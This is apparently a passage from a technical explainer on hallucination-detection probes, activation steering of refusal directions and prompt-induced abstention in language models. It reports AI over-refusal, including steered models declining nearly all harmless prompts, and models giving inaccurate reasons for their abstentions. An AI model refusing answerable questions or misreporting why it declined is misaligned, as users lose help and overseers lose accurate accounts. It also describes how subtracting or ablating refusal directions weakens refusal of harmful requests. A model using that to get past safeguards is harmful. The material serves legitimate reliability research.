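If a model would answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, a probe with h = 80% and f = 10% would fire on 80 of the questions the model would get wrong and 90 of those it would get right. Over-refusals would then make up 53% of all refusals. If the model would get half of the questions wrong, the same probe would fire correctly 400 times and wrongly 50 times, and the share of over-refusals would fall to 11%. Ardoin et al. and Galeone et al. tested their signals on balanced sets, so their results don't show how large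 this share becomes when the model can answer most questions.

The probe may still be worth using. At t = 0.75, it gains 3 points for each invented answer it prevents and loses 1 for each correct answer it stops, for a net gain of 80 × 3 − 90 = 150 points. At t = 0.5, it has a net loss of 10 points. These results agree with the threshold rule, because the model would have been right on 90 of the 170 questions where the probe fired, or 53%, which is below 0.75 but above 0.5.

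Few of the published signals are this good. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, h = 80% with f = 10% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. Che and Li measured 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. Under the same assumption, a signal with that AUROC would fire on about 46% of answerable questions if it were set to catch 80% of unanswerable ones, causing over 400 over-refusals in the example. Real latents don't follow bell curves, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the latent would make a poor trigger for refusals.

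The probe could still be a reasonable trigger for searches, because a false alarm then takes some extra time and money but the user usually still gets the right answer. In the original example, the system would search for 170 of the 1,000 questions instead of all of them, and it would still invent answers to 20 questions that the probe didn't flag.

A probe can also seem more useful than it is because it detects a refusal that the model is already about to give. Kazei fitted a probe at layer 28 of Qwen3 1.7B to separate the model's refusals from its wrong answers. To find out what the probe detected, Kazei translated its weights back into a direction in the model's own space and applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for tokens. Nearly all of this model's refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe was detecting that the model was about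 to write this phrase.

Such a probe would score well in a test but prevent almost no invented answers, because it would fire mainly when the model was going to decline anyway. A developer should fit the probe only on questions the model answers, so that it learns to separate right answers from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues similarly removed all refusals before searching for their uncertainty latent, but its AUROC of 0.732 was no better than that of the unknown-entity latent.

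Kazei also found that the difference between the two groups' average vectors points in a different direction from the probe. This difference contains more information about a question's topic and how recent its events are, so it is more likely than the probe to fire on a question just because the question concerns recent events.

#### Steering on every question

The weakness of steering with a fixed direction is that it pushes the model towards refusing every question, including those it can answer. If the push has the same effect on each question, it only moves the model's threshold for refusing and can't make answerable and unanswerable questions easier to tell apart.

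Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They used 11 sets of prompts, most of which a model should decline because the request is harmful, asks for something a language model can't do, or is too incomplete to answer. For each set, they computed the difference between the average vector for those prompts and the average vector for harmless ones, then steered three models along that difference.

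Every direction was tested on the same 200 prompts. Half of these deserved a refusal and half did not. The unsteered model had made the right choice on exactly half of each group, so accuracy before steering was 50% by design. A useful direction should raise accuracy by increasing refusals more on the prompts that deserve them than on the others.

None of the directions made the model refuse selectively to any useful extent. In Gemma 2 9B, the steered model refused 92–100% of the prompts it should have refused and 93–100% of the harmless ones, and accuracy stayed between 49% and 51.5%. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on both groups of prompts.

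The test is hard because the model had already mistakenly refused half of its harmless prompts, and the reported steering strengths are close to those with the maximum effect. But refusals in the two groups also rose together at lower strengths. Directions built from ten sparse autoencoder latents did slightly better in Gemma, reaching up to 56% accuracy. In Llama, most of them did worse than no steering, and the worst made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of the others.

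Steering can be more selective on easier questions. The rotated direction that Galeone and colleagues tested in Gemma 2 2B increased refusals about fake entities without affecting answers about 25 well-known facts. Presumably, steering that turns a doubtful answer into a refusal can leave a confident correct answer unchanged. CASAL avoids applying the same shift to every question by training a layer to shift known and unknown questions in opposite directions. An edit can also damage recall, as it may have done in Vicentino's test on Qwen3.6-27B.

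#### Steering only when a probe fires

A probe can select which questions to steer the model on, leaving most questions unaffected. A model steered towards refusal may still answer if it has strong evidence for an answer. The model also writes the refusal itself, so it can explain which part of the question it doesn't recognise.

To compare the methods on the earlier 1,000 questions, we assume steering makes the model refuse 90% of the questions it can't answer and 50% of those it can. The probe fires on the same 80 and 90 questions as before. The gains are relative to a model that answers everything.

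| Method | Invented answers prevented | Over-refusals | Gain at t = 0.5 | Gain at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse when the probe fires | 80 | 90 | −10 | +150 |
| Steer on every question | 90 | 450 | −360 | −180 |
| Steer when the probe fires | 72 | 45 | +27 | +171 |

The combination does best here because the model refuses a question only when two imperfect filters both flag it. However, the example assumes that the filters' errors are independent, and in practice they may not be. A question about an obscure film whose director the model happens to know could trigger the probe, and steering could also easily stop the model from answering it. In the worst case, steering stops all 90 of those correct answers, and the combination does worse than refusing outright because it still lets 8 more invented answers through.

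### Adjusting one kind of refusal can change another

A developer who adjusts how often a model refuses questions about unknown entities will want its refusals of harmful requests to stay the same. Whether that is possible depends on how much of their mechanism the two kinds of refusal share.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares three reasons for not answering in Qwen3 4B, a small model that can reason before it answers. The researchers built pairs of questions that differ only in the part that should stop the model from answering.

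| Reason to abstain | The model should abstain | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Unknowable | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (invented) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harmful | A request for help with something dangerous or illegal | A harmless request in the same form |

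For each reason, they took 64 pairs, computed the difference between the average vectors at the last token and scaled it to length one. They then steered at each layer in turn and had another model judge the replies to 128 new pairs per reason. Most results use a steering strength of +16 or −16. At a strength of 32, more than a tenth of replies broke down in some settings, for example by repeating the same token.

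Subtracting the matching direction in the middle layers reduced abstention for all three reasons. Adding it made the model abstain more often on ambiguous and unknowable questions, but Qwen already refused all the harmful requests, so that rate could not rise. Adding a direction also made the model decline more of the questions it should answer, as in the experiments by Joad and colleagues. Random directions had no consistent effect.

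Directions computed from pairs of questions with matched wording had consistently larger effects than those computed from unrelated sets of questions, such as invented entities from one dataset and real ones from another. This is presumably because the directions from unrelated sets also captured differences in topic and style. However, the researchers tested both kinds of direction on matched pairs, which may favour the directions that came from such pairs. Letting the model reason first made little difference, and the effects across layers with and without reasoning correlated at 0.93–0.94.

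Steering with the direction for one reason to abstain also changed abstention for other reasons. The direction for ambiguous questions affected unknowable questions but not harmful requests. The directions for unknowable questions and harmful requests each affected both other kinds. In one example, Qwen's original answer was that it didn't recall a character called Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. After the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the answer named an actress who doesn't exist. In another, subtracting the direction for ambiguous questions produced an answer that credited the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, to a fantasy novelist.

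These effects occur even though the directions are far from parallel. With each direction taken at the layer where it works best, the cosine is 0.19 between unknowable and harmful, 0.16 between ambiguous and unknowable, and 0.09 between ambiguous and harmful. If two directions at the same layer have a cosine of 0.19, a push of 16 along one also moves the vector by 16 × 0.19 ≈ 3 along the other. Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects from small pushes along the matching direction, so an overlap of this size could matter. Later layers may also combine the signals, which a cosine would not measure.

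Son and colleagues found much higher cosines, 0.70–0.79, probably in part because they kept only prompts that all six of their models refused. Both of their directions therefore include whatever accompanies the decision to decline. Itai and colleagues chose questions the model should decline, whether or not it did, and compared directions from different layers.

In all three studies, steering towards one kind of refusal tended to produce refusals in general. The choice of direction mainly affects the reason the model gives. In the experiments by Joad and colleagues, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Son and colleagues also steered with only the parts of the knowledge and safety directions that the two don't share. The knowledge part led to replies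 about missing information, and the safety part led to replies about harm. If a developer steers with the safety direction, a user who asks about an obscure director could therefore get a reply about harm.

Removing a direction is more specific than adding one. Joad and colleagues removed each of their directions from every layer and counted how many refusals this turned into other replies. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction changed at most 14% of them, but removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories changed 81%. So there is a large shared component that no single category's direction captures well. This can be consistent with the strong cross-effects of subtraction in Qwen, because removal sets the position along a direction to zero, while subtracting 16 can push it well below zero, into a range that ordinary questions may never reach.

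For a developer, the main risk is in making a model less cautious. If a model declines too many questions about little-known people, subtracting its unknowable direction may make it more helpful, but Itai and colleagues warn that this could also weaken its refusal of harmful requests. Steering the other way is safer but may make the model decline harmless requests of every kind. Son and colleagues suggest that changing one kind of refusal without the other would require targeting the upper layers, where the two separate, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, a developer who adjusts one kind of refusal needs to retest the others. Joad and colleagues had no separate category for missing knowledge, so the evidence that knowledge refusals behave this way comes mainly from the other two studies.

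### When the prompt itself causes abstention

A model may also abstain because the prompt offers that option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic questions that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every question had a definite answer. When they asked the same questions with "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The largest drop was in GPT-5.4-nano, from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two datasets.

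The wording of the abstention hardly mattered. "I don't know" and "Indeterminate" worked as well as "Unknown", and "Triangular" and "Cerulean" worked nearly as well. One model's output described choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention.

When Ling and colleagues asked the abandoned questions again without the extra option, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers take this as proof that the models could answer. This is less clear under the threshold rule, because a model that is 66% sure should answer if t is 0.5 and decline if t is 0.75, and the prompt gave no threshold. The average may also combine questions the model could solve reliably with others on which it was guessing.

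The models' explanations were wrong in any case. When asked why they had abstained, they attributed 95–100% of the cases to the question having no answer, not to their own limits. Besides imitation, training data may have contributed to this. Both datasets also contain questions for which "Unknown" is the correct label, although the researchers left those out of this test. A model trained on such questions might treat any third option as a sign that some conclusions can't be settled.

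The effect was small for multiple-choice questions, where models chose "Unknown" 0.2–7.4% of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, they chose it for about 2% of questions, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. An "Unknown" option may therefore do little harm on questions of fact. But these questions list the correct answer among the choices, which makes them easier than an open question such as who directed a film. The harm is less clear for open questions, because Lu and colleagues tested inviting models to reply "I don't know" only on made-up entities.

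The wording of a prompt can change a model's threshold for refusing without changing what the model knows. A developer who sets a probe's threshold with one prompt and then adds a line inviting the model to admit uncertainty may get far more refusals than planned. Developers therefore need to test the probe's threshold and the prompt together, both on questions the model can answer and on questions it can't.
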